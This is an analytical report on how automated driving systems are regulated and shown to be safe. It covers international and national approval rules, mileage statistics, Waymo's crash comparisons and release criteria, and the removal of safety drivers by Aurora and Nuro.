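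The choice can change whether an ADS passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A reference driver who needs one second to react and then brakes hard would hit her at about 37 km/h. An ADS that reacts in half a second would hit her at about 11 km/h, so it passes easily. But if she had been standing at the kerb looking at her phone, a careful driver would have slowed down before she moved, and an ADS that kept going at 50 km/h would fail the comparison with that driver. A manufacturer that used only the reaction-time model could miss this failure, so assessors should ask for both kinds of evidence.

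The guidance may also arrive weeks after Regulation 185 takes effect. The working party responsible for automated vehicles has put it forward for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the regulation to member countries as a draft on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, and it enters into force the same day, which would be around 30 January 2027. Countries that object, or that give notice that they will not apply it yet, are not bound from that date. This procedure takes much longer than the roughly one month that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave in June.

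GTR 26 has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of the 1998 treaty is expected to begin the process of adopting some or all of the text into national law, and must explain in writing if it finds it cannot.

### Four national systems

The World Forum also amended about 90 vehicle regulations, partly to cover vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. National authorities still decide whether such a vehicle may carry people, and they differ most in how much they check beforehand.

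| | Who approves? | Against which criterion? | Which human must remain available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle; some states also license driverless operation | Federal vehicle standards before sale; no unreasonable risk afterwards; state conditions | None under federal vehicle standards; California requires a link to a remote operator |
| Great Britain | The Secretary of State for Transport, in addition to type approval | Able to travel safely and legally; the draft principles specify careful and competent driving | A user-in-charge who can take over on request, or a licensed operator if there is no such user |
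| Germany | The federal motor transport authority for the vehicle, and the authority under state law for the area | Able to do the whole driving task in that area and obey traffic law | A technical supervisor |
| China | National ministries for the vehicle, and cities for its operation | National technical requirements and local conditions | A safety officer on board, or a remote one for fully automated taxis if the city agrees |

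### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA checks some of them later. No federal standard covers how well an ADS drives. Sidley notes that the law requires these standards to be specific and objective, which suits a braking distance much better than a safety case. The firm thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. If software drives dangerously, NHTSA can demand a recall for unreasonable risk, but only after the cars are on the road.

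Many federal standards assume that the vehicle has a driver, so they can block a car without manual controls even if it drives well. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The company originally self-certified that the vehicle met the standards, and NHTSA investigated. In 2025 the agency closed the investigation and allowed Zoox to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads, on condition that the company withdrew its claim of full compliance. In July 2026 Zoox obtained a further exemption.

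Federal law generally limits exemptions of this kind to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12-month period. Depending on the grounds for the application, the manufacturer may have to show that the exempt vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. This is another criterion, which compares the vehicle with other vehicles rather than with a driver. Consumer Reports worries that judgments about overall safety are less transparent than enforceable standards. The cap at least limits the damage from a wrong decision, and NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption.

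Tesla's two-seat Cybercab also has no steering wheel or pedals. In September 2026 federal regulators opened a probe into how Tesla had certified it. A manufacturer that can truthfully certify a vehicle needs no exemption and may build as many as it likes, which matters a great deal commercially. If a certified vehicle turns out not to comply, the manufacturer normally has to recall it. Opening a probe does not establish that the certification was wrong. Even a finding that the Cybercab complies would be little evidence that it drives safely, because the standards concern its equipment.

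US states decide whether a driverless vehicle may use their roads. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and a second state agency regulates paid passenger trips. Texas long required no permit, but a law passed in 2025 introduced state authorisation for commercial driverless operation. This authorisation depends largely on the company's own statements, for example that the vehicle can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, so the same car can face a much more detailed examination in another state.

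The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would replace much of this with a federal framework. NHTSA has also begun updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, possible chapters include safety management systems, safety cases and remote assistance, and the public can comment until 31 July 2027. These topics overlap heavily with the UN text, but companies would not have to follow the guidance.

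### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to pass a *self-driving test* before the Secretary of State can authorise it. To pass, the vehicle must have a feature that can drive it autonomously, safely and legally. The Act does not count driving as autonomous if a person, whether in the driver's seat or in a control room, is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately.

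The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make roads in Great Britain safer overall. The second aim covers effects that a test of one vehicle would not show, such as extra traffic if cheap robotaxis drew passengers away from trains.

In June 2026 the Department for Transport published draft principles that set the standard at careful and competent driving, and no higher. Its main reasons are that a higher standard would go beyond the international rules, could delay vehicles that would save lives, and has no measurable definition. The last reason is weak, because "careful and competent" has no agreed measure either. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported that standard and 39 per cent opposed it, and many wanted a clearer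 definition. The department's argument that this standard is already higher than average driving is more convincing, and it cites Waymo's crash record as evidence that an ADS can beat the average.

There is also some evidence for setting a higher standard. The department reports that DG Cities, a consultancy, found that a standard above careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support. If backlash is the main danger of early release, this support is a separate reason for a higher standard, although it would have to be weighed against the harm from delay.

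The principles deliberately exclude the handover of control from the car to a *user-in-charge*, the person in the vehicle who must be able to take over when prompted. Other parts of the British rules are meant to cover this. A car that drives very well could still be dangerous if it hands over badly, so the authorisation process will have to consider driving and handover together. The department has yet to consult on the details of that process.

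### Germany and China

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021. The vehicle needs a federal operating permit, and the authority responsible under state law then checks whether it suits the particular area. This second check is useful because the same shuttle may be safe on a quiet industrial estate and unsafe on a road with fast cyclists and tram tracks. The European Union has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, whose current version dates from March 2026.

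German law requires a *technical supervisor*, a qualified person who can remotely switch off the vehicle's driving function and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If a fallen branch blocks the lane, for example, the vehicle might propose crossing a solid line, and the supervisor can allow it. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously and is not relied on for emergency braking. If the vehicle cannot continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, so the system does not depend on sustained human vigilance, which people are bad at.

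China also divides the decision between levels of government. National ministries decide which vehicles may enter the market, at first through pilot programmes, while cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen permit operation on their own roads. Guidelines from the Ministry of Transport allow fully automated taxis to have a remote safety officer instead of one on board, if the city government agrees and each remote officer is responsible for no more than three vehicles. Germany's traffic act sets no fixed ratio. A fixed ratio is easy to enforce, but three vehicles may be too many if the officer has to prevent collisions, and an officer who only answers questions may be able to handle more.

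China's representative told a UN session in January 2026 that her country's regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore reuse much of its safety case for Regulation 185 in China, but would also have to meet the additional requirements. In the United States, it could use the same safety case to persuade a state regulator or a court, although no federal rule requires one.

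## Measuring whether the system is safe enough

A safety case for any of these authorities has to support a claim about how rarely the car will injure or kill people. Deaths are so rare per mile that a developer cannot measure their rate before release. The developer has to rely on indirect evidence at first and check the claim against real crashes later.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has a constant rate of *r* deaths per mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is e⁻ʳⁿ. To show with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, the developer has to drive far enough for this probability to fall to 1 − *C*. Solving for *n* gives

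n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. They used the American rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads and people drove nearly 3 trillion miles, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

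A single death changes the conclusion:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

A car that is 20 per cent safer than the average driver would also probably fail this test, because it has only a 9 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's estimate that a developer would need about 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant.

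The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), so it needs about 16 months to drive 275 million miles. If the company changes the software during that time, the earlier miles were, strictly speaking, driven by a different system, so the count must restart.

Injuries are much easier to measure. Waymo estimates that, on the streets where its cars operate, human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes and 3.77 injury crashes of any kind per million miles. By the same formula, about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, or 800,000 without any injury crash, would be enough to show a lower rate.

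### What earlier evidence can save

A developer usually has some reason to believe that the car is safe before it drives the first test mile. Bayesian methods express this belief as a *prior* probability and update it with the miles driven. Suppose, for simplicity, that the car is either ten times safer than the average driver or no safer at all:

| Initial confidence that the car is ten times safer | Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
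|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 300 million |
| 90% | 0 | 76 million |
| 90% | 1 | 311 million |

The prior reduces the test driving needed by more than 200 million miles, but a single death cancels that reduction. The final 95 per cent confidence is unjustified if the initial 90 per cent was based on wishful thinking.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior consistent with what the assessor is prepared to claim. In its example, 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of 275 million. If 43 people die during the test, however, the method requires 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

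A prior can also carry evidence across a software update. If regression tests make it very likely that the new version is no worse, some of the old mileage still counts as evidence, and the amount depends on those tests.

### Scenario tests, simulation and near misses

Most miles are uneventful, so developers test dangerous situations separately. They estimate how often a situation occurs and how often the car crashes in it, and multiply the two. In a hypothetical example, if a child runs out between parked cars once every 20,000 miles and the car hits the child in one of every 5,000 cases, there is one such collision per 100 million miles. To show that the car hits the child in fewer than 1 in 5,000 cases, the developer needs about 15,000 simulated runs without a collision, which a computer cluster can finish overnight.

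The 15,000 simulated runs have to resemble real streets, including how children move and how well the brakes grip. Many simulators give the planning software a perfect list of objects, so they cannot show when the cameras would have missed a child. Tests on a track with real sensors and dummies can partly check for this, but a team can repeat each one only a few dozen times. Neither method covers a situation missing from the catalogue.

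Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative, because a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will rarely start a crash of that kind.

Near misses, such as moments when the time to collision drops below a second, are far more common than crashes, so developers can measure their rate sooner. Developers can use them to predict crashes only if they know the ratio of near misses to crashes, and an ADS can change that ratio. A car that reacts quickly may come closer to others without hitting them, and one that brakes whenever its detections are uncertain may have few near misses with vehicles ahead but get hit from behind.

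### The attentive driver and the Santa Monica crash

Waymo also compares its software with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. The model estimates when such a person would start to react to a hazard and whether they would avoid it. This driver is a harder standard to meet than the average driver. Waymo cannot turn the standard into a crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive while fully attentive.

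On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that the child was nine and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a tall SUV and that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

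The claim is plausible, though limited. With the hard braking assumed earlier for the pedestrian crossing, a car travels about 3.6 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph, and 1.3 metres while slowing from 17 to 14 mph. The model driver therefore brakes 2.3 metres later, or 0.3 seconds later at 17 mph. A computer can easily react that much faster than a person.

But a careful person might have been driving slower than 17 mph. If the same attentive human had approached at 10 mph, they would have stopped before reaching the child, even if they reacted 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo car did. Waymo's comparison accounts for the driver's reaction but not their choice of approach speed.

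NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the car had approached cautiously enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars around. The NTSB opened its own investigation. Opening these investigations doesn't settle whether the 14 mph figure is right. Checking it would require the car's recorded data and the model's settings.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

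California has long required companies that test with safety drivers to report *disengagements*, which occur when the driver takes over or the system hands back control. Journalists used to rank developers by the number of miles driven per disengagement.

The ranking favors developers that test on easy roads, since one testing in a quiet suburb will have fewer disengagements than one in central San Francisco. It also depends on what each company tells its safety drivers. Waymo simulated its 2019 takeovers around Phoenix and found at least 1,000 takeovers for each contact prevented. A company could therefore cut its count sharply by telling drivers to wait longer, but this would make its tests more dangerous. Disengagements remain useful inside a company, where engineers can replay each one and fix the cause.

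### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes the largest record of driverless operation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That was still the latest figure Waymo had released as of 25 November 2026.

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
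|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and numbers of avoided crashes. The intervals were calculated from Waymo's counts with the exact Poisson method, assuming the human rate is known, so they may differ slightly from Waymo's. They reflect only random variation, not errors in the benchmark.

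Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA's Standing General Order has required of all ADS operators since 2021. Its data on human drivers comes from police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, excluding freeways, with more weight given to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes for both groups, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Dividing human crashes by human miles would make people look nearly twice as safe as they are.

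Waymo's reported reduction in serious-injury crashes has changed little between releases, from 92 per cent in an earlier one to 94 per cent at 220 million miles and 95 per cent now. The releases share data, so they do not independently confirm one another. The last two imply the same three serious crashes, with none added in the latest 50 million miles. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains one, so the latest reduction could still shrink.

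### Testing the comparison

Waymo has an interest in the result, and critics cited by Quartz want more independent evaluations. Waymo replies that peer-reviewed journals have published its methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Outsiders can check the crashes against federal reports, but only Waymo supplies the mileage.

The average human driver is a lenient benchmark. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average, Waymo's three serious crashes would compare with 29 instead of 58. That would still be a reduction of 90 per cent, or at least 70 per cent at the cautious end of the interval.

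Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics object to comparing new cars that have costly sensors with a fleet that includes old cars. They say the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the whole human-driven fleet and 90 per cent fewer than cars from 2018 to 2021. The types of crash that Waymo reduces are also evidence against the objection. Its largest reduction among common injury crashes is at junctions, with 15 crashes against an expected 404, and automatic braking has so far done little to prevent crashes there.

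The correction for under-reporting is easier to test. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises its estimate of human crashes with any reported injury to compensate. Without the correction, that estimate would be about 696 crashes, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The uncorrected comparison understates the reduction, because Waymo has to report minor-injury crashes that two human drivers might settle between themselves. The rows for serious injuries and airbags do not include this correction.

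The location adjustment matters more than the other choices. IIHS, the insurers' research body, calculated its own human rates, which can be compared with Waymo's:

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's, without the under-reporting correction | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
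| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The Waymo and IIHS figures agree almost perfectly for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but for San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high, even without the under-reporting correction. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the streets its cars use, many of them in the dense centre. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but San Francisco supplies more than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes, so the overall reduction depends heavily on the figure used for that city. With the IIHS rate for San Francisco and no under-reporting correction anywhere, the reduction would fall to 57 per cent, which still favours Waymo and is close to the worst case that the published numbers allow.

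Finally, many of the cars are driving empty to their next passenger, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo points out that its measure includes people outside the car. It also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 per cent.

### What IIHS found

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. They removed the crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, instead of correcting the human figures upwards. After reading the narratives of 977 incidents involving several companies, they excluded about a quarter, for instance because the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They judged 159 of the remaining 736 to be possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars in driverless operation.

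Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, and its cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often. They were also hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but the confidence interval for that figure includes zero.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human benchmark in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, where the broad benchmark probably disadvantages Waymo. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on two crashes. The rate for crashes involving cyclists was slightly above the human rate, but it was based on three crashes and the uncertainty interval was so wide that the result means little. Waymo's later data on cyclists are much more informative.

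Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the study was a preprint when IIHS released it in July 2026. It is also not fully independent because Teoh and colleagues used Waymo's mileage figures, and two of them had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo employees. Even so, two methods with different weaknesses gave almost the same estimate of the reduction in injury crashes.

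In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list, Koopman repeats his objection that net crash rates can hide concentrations of risk. The school buses in Austin are an example. Waymo agrees that its crash record does not establish whether the cars are "safe enough" and says that its safety case has to do that before release. The public can examine the crash record in detail, but not the evidence behind the safety case.

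### Why Tesla and the others cannot be ranked

Operators have to report crashes but not the miles they drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

Raw crash counts are a poor measure of safety because they don't account for miles driven or severity. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 crashes on California's dashboard for automated vehicles by 19 November 2026. That would be alarming if Waymo drove half of the state's automated miles, but unremarkable if it drove 95 per cent of them. Many of the crashes are also trivial. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo has reported to NHTSA, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less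 than 1 mph.

Tesla publishes the distance between collisions for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its level 2 system, so the figure describes the car and its driver together. In the first case of the earlier supervision model, such a record would make the car look almost five times as safe as it would be alone. Tesla's customers also drive many miles on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than in cities, and the company counts crashes by different rules.

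The IIHS study judged 35 per cent of Cruise's reported crashes to be possibly reportable to the police, compared with 18 per cent of Waymo's. This doesn't show that Cruise crashed more often, because a company can lower its share by reporting more scratches. To rank operators, regulators would need mileage by month, city and road type, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring operators to report most of this.

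### What the figures support

Automated cars cannot be fairly compared with human drivers on crashes that only damage property. Since June 2025, the federal order has exempted many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage from reporting, but not those in which the automated car struck something or no other vehicle was involved. Waymo (2025) stopped publishing its comparison for this category because no human crash data are collected under the same rule.

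The evidence is strongest for injuries and airbag deployments on city streets, where Waymo's cars did better than human drivers on every benchmark tried above. They very probably also have fewer serious-injury crashes there, but three events are too few to tell whether the reduction is closer to 85 or 99 per cent. The evidence for single cities is weaker still. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo had no serious crashes by March 2026, while human drivers would have had an estimated 1.2 over the same mileage. An average human driver would have had about a 30 per cent chance of having none.

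Nobody has yet shown that Waymo reduces deaths, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary roads. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars were involved in one or none over that distance, that would point to a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence, while two would fall just short of that confidence level. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, such as one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo car and a person in another vehicle died.

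Both comparisons exclude freeways, so none of these results apply there. California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. If human drivers had one serious-injury crash per 10 million freeway miles, Waymo would need to drive 30 million freeway miles without such a crash to show that it has a lower rate.

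## Deciding to remove the safety driver

Before a company removes its first safety driver, its evidence comes from simulations, track tests and miles driven under supervision, because it has no driverless miles to analyse. The safety case has to show why this evidence also applies to a car without a supervisor.

### Claim, evidence and doubt

A safety case starts with a *claim*, here "this vehicle needs no safety driver on these streets". Engineers divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with *evidence*, such as a test report. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. A *defeater* is a doubt that, if justified, would mean the evidence doesn't support the claim, even though the evidence is genuine.

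The following fragment, with invented figures, is for a developer that wants to run driverless cars in a suburb at speeds up to 45 mph, in dry weather or light rain.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Without a safety driver, the car has fewer injury crashes than an average driver | No injury crash in 1 million supervised miles, or in replays of every takeover | The software changed during the test |
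| After a fault, the car reaches a minimal risk condition | It stopped safely after all 500 faults that engineers triggered on a track | The track has a wide shoulder, but many of the streets have none |
| The car stays within its ODD | It refused all 200 trips for which the forecast was heavy rain | Rain can start during a trip |
| Nobody outside the car has to prevent a crash | It handled 300 simulated emergencies without a data connection | The simulator gave it a perfect list of objects |

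A million miles without an injury crash shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 3.0 per million miles. That is below the human rate of 3.77 on the streets where Waymo operates, so it supports the first claim if the system stayed the same throughout. But a reviewer notices that the developer replaced the pedestrian detector after 700,000 miles. The remaining 300,000 miles show only that the rate is below 10 per million, which is not enough. The developer can drive another 500,000 miles without an injury crash, or show with regression tests that the new detector is no worse than the old one.

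The reviewer also questions the 3.77, because it is an average that includes the dense centre of San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for Phoenix is only 1.95, and if the suburb is more like Phoenix, the developer needs about 1.5 million miles with the current software. The reviewer raises both doubts without a new test, by looking for reasons why the claim might be false.

### What the standards add

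UL 4600 gives a reviewer a long list of topics that a safety case must address and mistakes that developers commonly make. It also calls for an independent assessment and for indicators that show, after release, whether the safety case's claims still hold. ISO/TS 5083 is more useful for producing the evidence, because it covers level 3 and 4 systems from design through verification and validation to operation. Neither document sets a crash rate at which a developer may remove the safety driver.

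A developer can follow both and still write its safety case to reach a conclusion it has already chosen, as happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that those responsible had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Developers may be tempted to make the same assumption about a fleet that has driven for years with safety drivers.

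Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, since their writers collect evidence for a conclusion they have already stated. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) concedes that this criticism may apply to Waymo's safety case too. In response, Waymo added two columns to its tables of claims. One lists limitations, and in the other the writers must name an alternative and explain why they rejected it. The writers also do not run the tests, and a separate internal reviewer checks their work for bias.

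These are sensible precautions, but these people all work for Waymo, and it is easy to fill a column with weak counter-arguments. A better test would be to give an outside team access to the evidence and ask it to find defeaters.

### Waymo's twelve release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a version of its system is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before it first removes the safety driver, and also before it makes safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or introduces new vehicles.

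| What they can detect | Criteria | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Faults, design gaps and ways for an attacker to get in | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Engineers analyse hazards and vulnerabilities, and test each requirement |
| Poor reactions in dangerous situations | Collision avoidance testing; high severity assessment | Waymo compares the car with a model of an attentive driver when others cause a conflict, and tracks how often new high-injury scenarios turn up |
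| Too many crashes, overall or with one group | Predicted collision risk; vulnerable road user interactions | Waymo predicts crashes per million miles from real and simulated events, and examines pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists separately |
| Bad driving that may not lead to a crash | Rules of the road compliance; impeded progress | Waymo measures how often the car breaks traffic law, stops improperly or gets stranded |
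| Known problems that nobody has resolved | Conservative severity estimates; risk management | Engineers rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, and set deadlines for risks above "very low" |
| Problems that appear after release | Field safety | Staff monitor the fleet and can suspend all or part of the service |

Each criterion is meant to catch problems that the others miss. For example, a car that rarely crashes but drives past stopped school buses would do well on predicted collisions and badly on traffic law. Yet Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin. The tests may have lacked the right situations, the target may have been too lenient, or Waymo may have approved the software despite a poor result. Outsiders can't tell which from the published criteria.

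### Who decides when the criteria conflict

Each criterion has an owner who recommends a target and later reports how the new version performed. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and makes the final decision on the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

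The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude dense fog from the ODD, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, or limit how many miles the cars drive in each city. A mileage limit reduces the expected number of crashes, but not the danger to a pedestrian who encounters one of the cars. It is therefore a poor reason to accept a known problem, though it does help limit the harm from an unexpected one.

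Suppose a new version brakes earlier for pedestrians and hits fewer of them in simulation, but also stops more often for no reason and blocks traffic. Waymo has no formula for weighing these results, and no criterion formally takes priority. Favarò and colleagues describe the decision as a qualitative judgment about all twelve criteria. They write that one failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked a release or restricted a service already running. In 2023, Waymo sounded stricter, writing that failure to meet targets "will delay the approval process".

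Some judgment is unavoidable, because a formula would need a number for how many delayed ambulances are as bad as one broken leg. But if a board can approve a release despite a missed target, it should have to record its reasons, and someone outside the company should be able to read them.

### The missing thresholds

The 2025 paper contains no numerical thresholds. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should agree first on which measures to use and then on minimum values. They add that other Waymo publications explain how the company sets some of its targets.

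This argument has some merit. If two companies use different simulators, their predictions of one crash per million miles may not be equivalent, and companies could quickly start tuning for a published figure. However, the argument only shows that Waymo's thresholds shouldn't be an industry standard yet. Waymo could still publish them as its own. Unless it does, outsiders can't tell how demanding the thresholds are or whether Waymo relaxed one after a bad result. A reasonable compromise would be for Waymo to give them to a regulator or an independent auditor before the tests begin.

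### Aurora's framework and its observer

Aurora, an American company that develops driverless lorries, published its Safety Case Framework in 2021. The main claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims, each divided into more detailed ones, support it: the vehicle drives proficiently when everything works, it is fail-safe when something breaks, it is resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, the company keeps improving it, and the company is trustworthy.

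Aurora's framework sets out what the company believes it has to prove, so outsiders can look for missing claims. Waymo's criteria show more clearly how a company measures its system and who makes the decision. Neither publication includes the test results needed to check a particular release.

Aurora declared its safety case for driverless operation complete in April 2025 and began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston around the end of that month. On 16 May it announced that an observer would return to the driver's seat. Chris Urmson, its chief executive, said the lorry's manufacturer, PACCAR, had asked for this because of prototype parts in the vehicle, which he did not identify. He said that Aurora considered the observer unnecessary for safety and that the observer would not drive.

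This shows that PACCAR, which built the lorry, was not convinced by Aurora's finished safety case, but it does not show that Aurora's software was unsafe. An automated lorry's brakes, steering and power supply must work without a human backup, so the manufacturer has good reason to want a say. Ideally, PACCAR would have accepted the safety case before the first driverless trip.

Later miles with an observer in the cab are weaker evidence than miles with an empty cab, unless Aurora can show that its observers never influenced the driving. An observer adds little protection while the lorry is moving unless they would grab the wheel in an emergency, which would make them a safety driver in practice.

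### From the test track to the public

Companies usually remove the safety driver in stages, each of which exposes more people to the system or takes away a protection.

| Stage | What the company can learn | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Closed course | How the car handles staged dangers and faults | Test staff |
| Supervised road tests | How it copes with real traffic | Road users, with a safety driver as backup |
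| Empty-vehicle tests | What happens when nobody on board can correct it, move it or talk to the police | Road users, without that backup |
| Rides for employees | How passengers board, leave and react to unexpected stops | Employees as well |
| Rides for the public | How the service works for people who know little about it | Passengers as well |

Within each stage, it is best to add one new condition at a time. If a company adds night driving, rain and a new district in the same week and near misses double, it will have trouble finding out why. Adding them one at a time is slower, but makes it clear which change to undo.

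Nuro followed this sequence fairly closely with the Lucid Gravity, an electric SUV it is preparing for Uber. In autumn 2025, Lucid announced closed-course tests in Las Vegas and supervised tests around San Francisco. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* reports that testing with a driver began in December. Uber employees could take rides with a safety driver from April 2026, according to Electrek. In May, California permitted driverless tests in two counties, day and night, at up to 45 mph. InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* reports that the permit allows testing in light rain and light to moderate fog.

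On 24 November the companies announced that they had started driverless tests, but only in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, all in one of the two counties. Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante en la Bahía* (2026) reports that before that, the cars had driven the Las Vegas course with nobody on board while people crossed in front of them and other vehicles ignored their right of way. Employees are due to ride next. In Houston, where the service is to start later in 2027, the cars still have operators.

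The driverless cars differ slightly from the ones Nuro tested under supervision, which weakens the case for removing the safety driver. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that all 100-plus cars have upgraded hardware and software. If only the computer is new, most of the earlier evidence might remain valid, but a new camera could change what the network detects in every scene. Nuro has to explain in its safety case which earlier results still apply.

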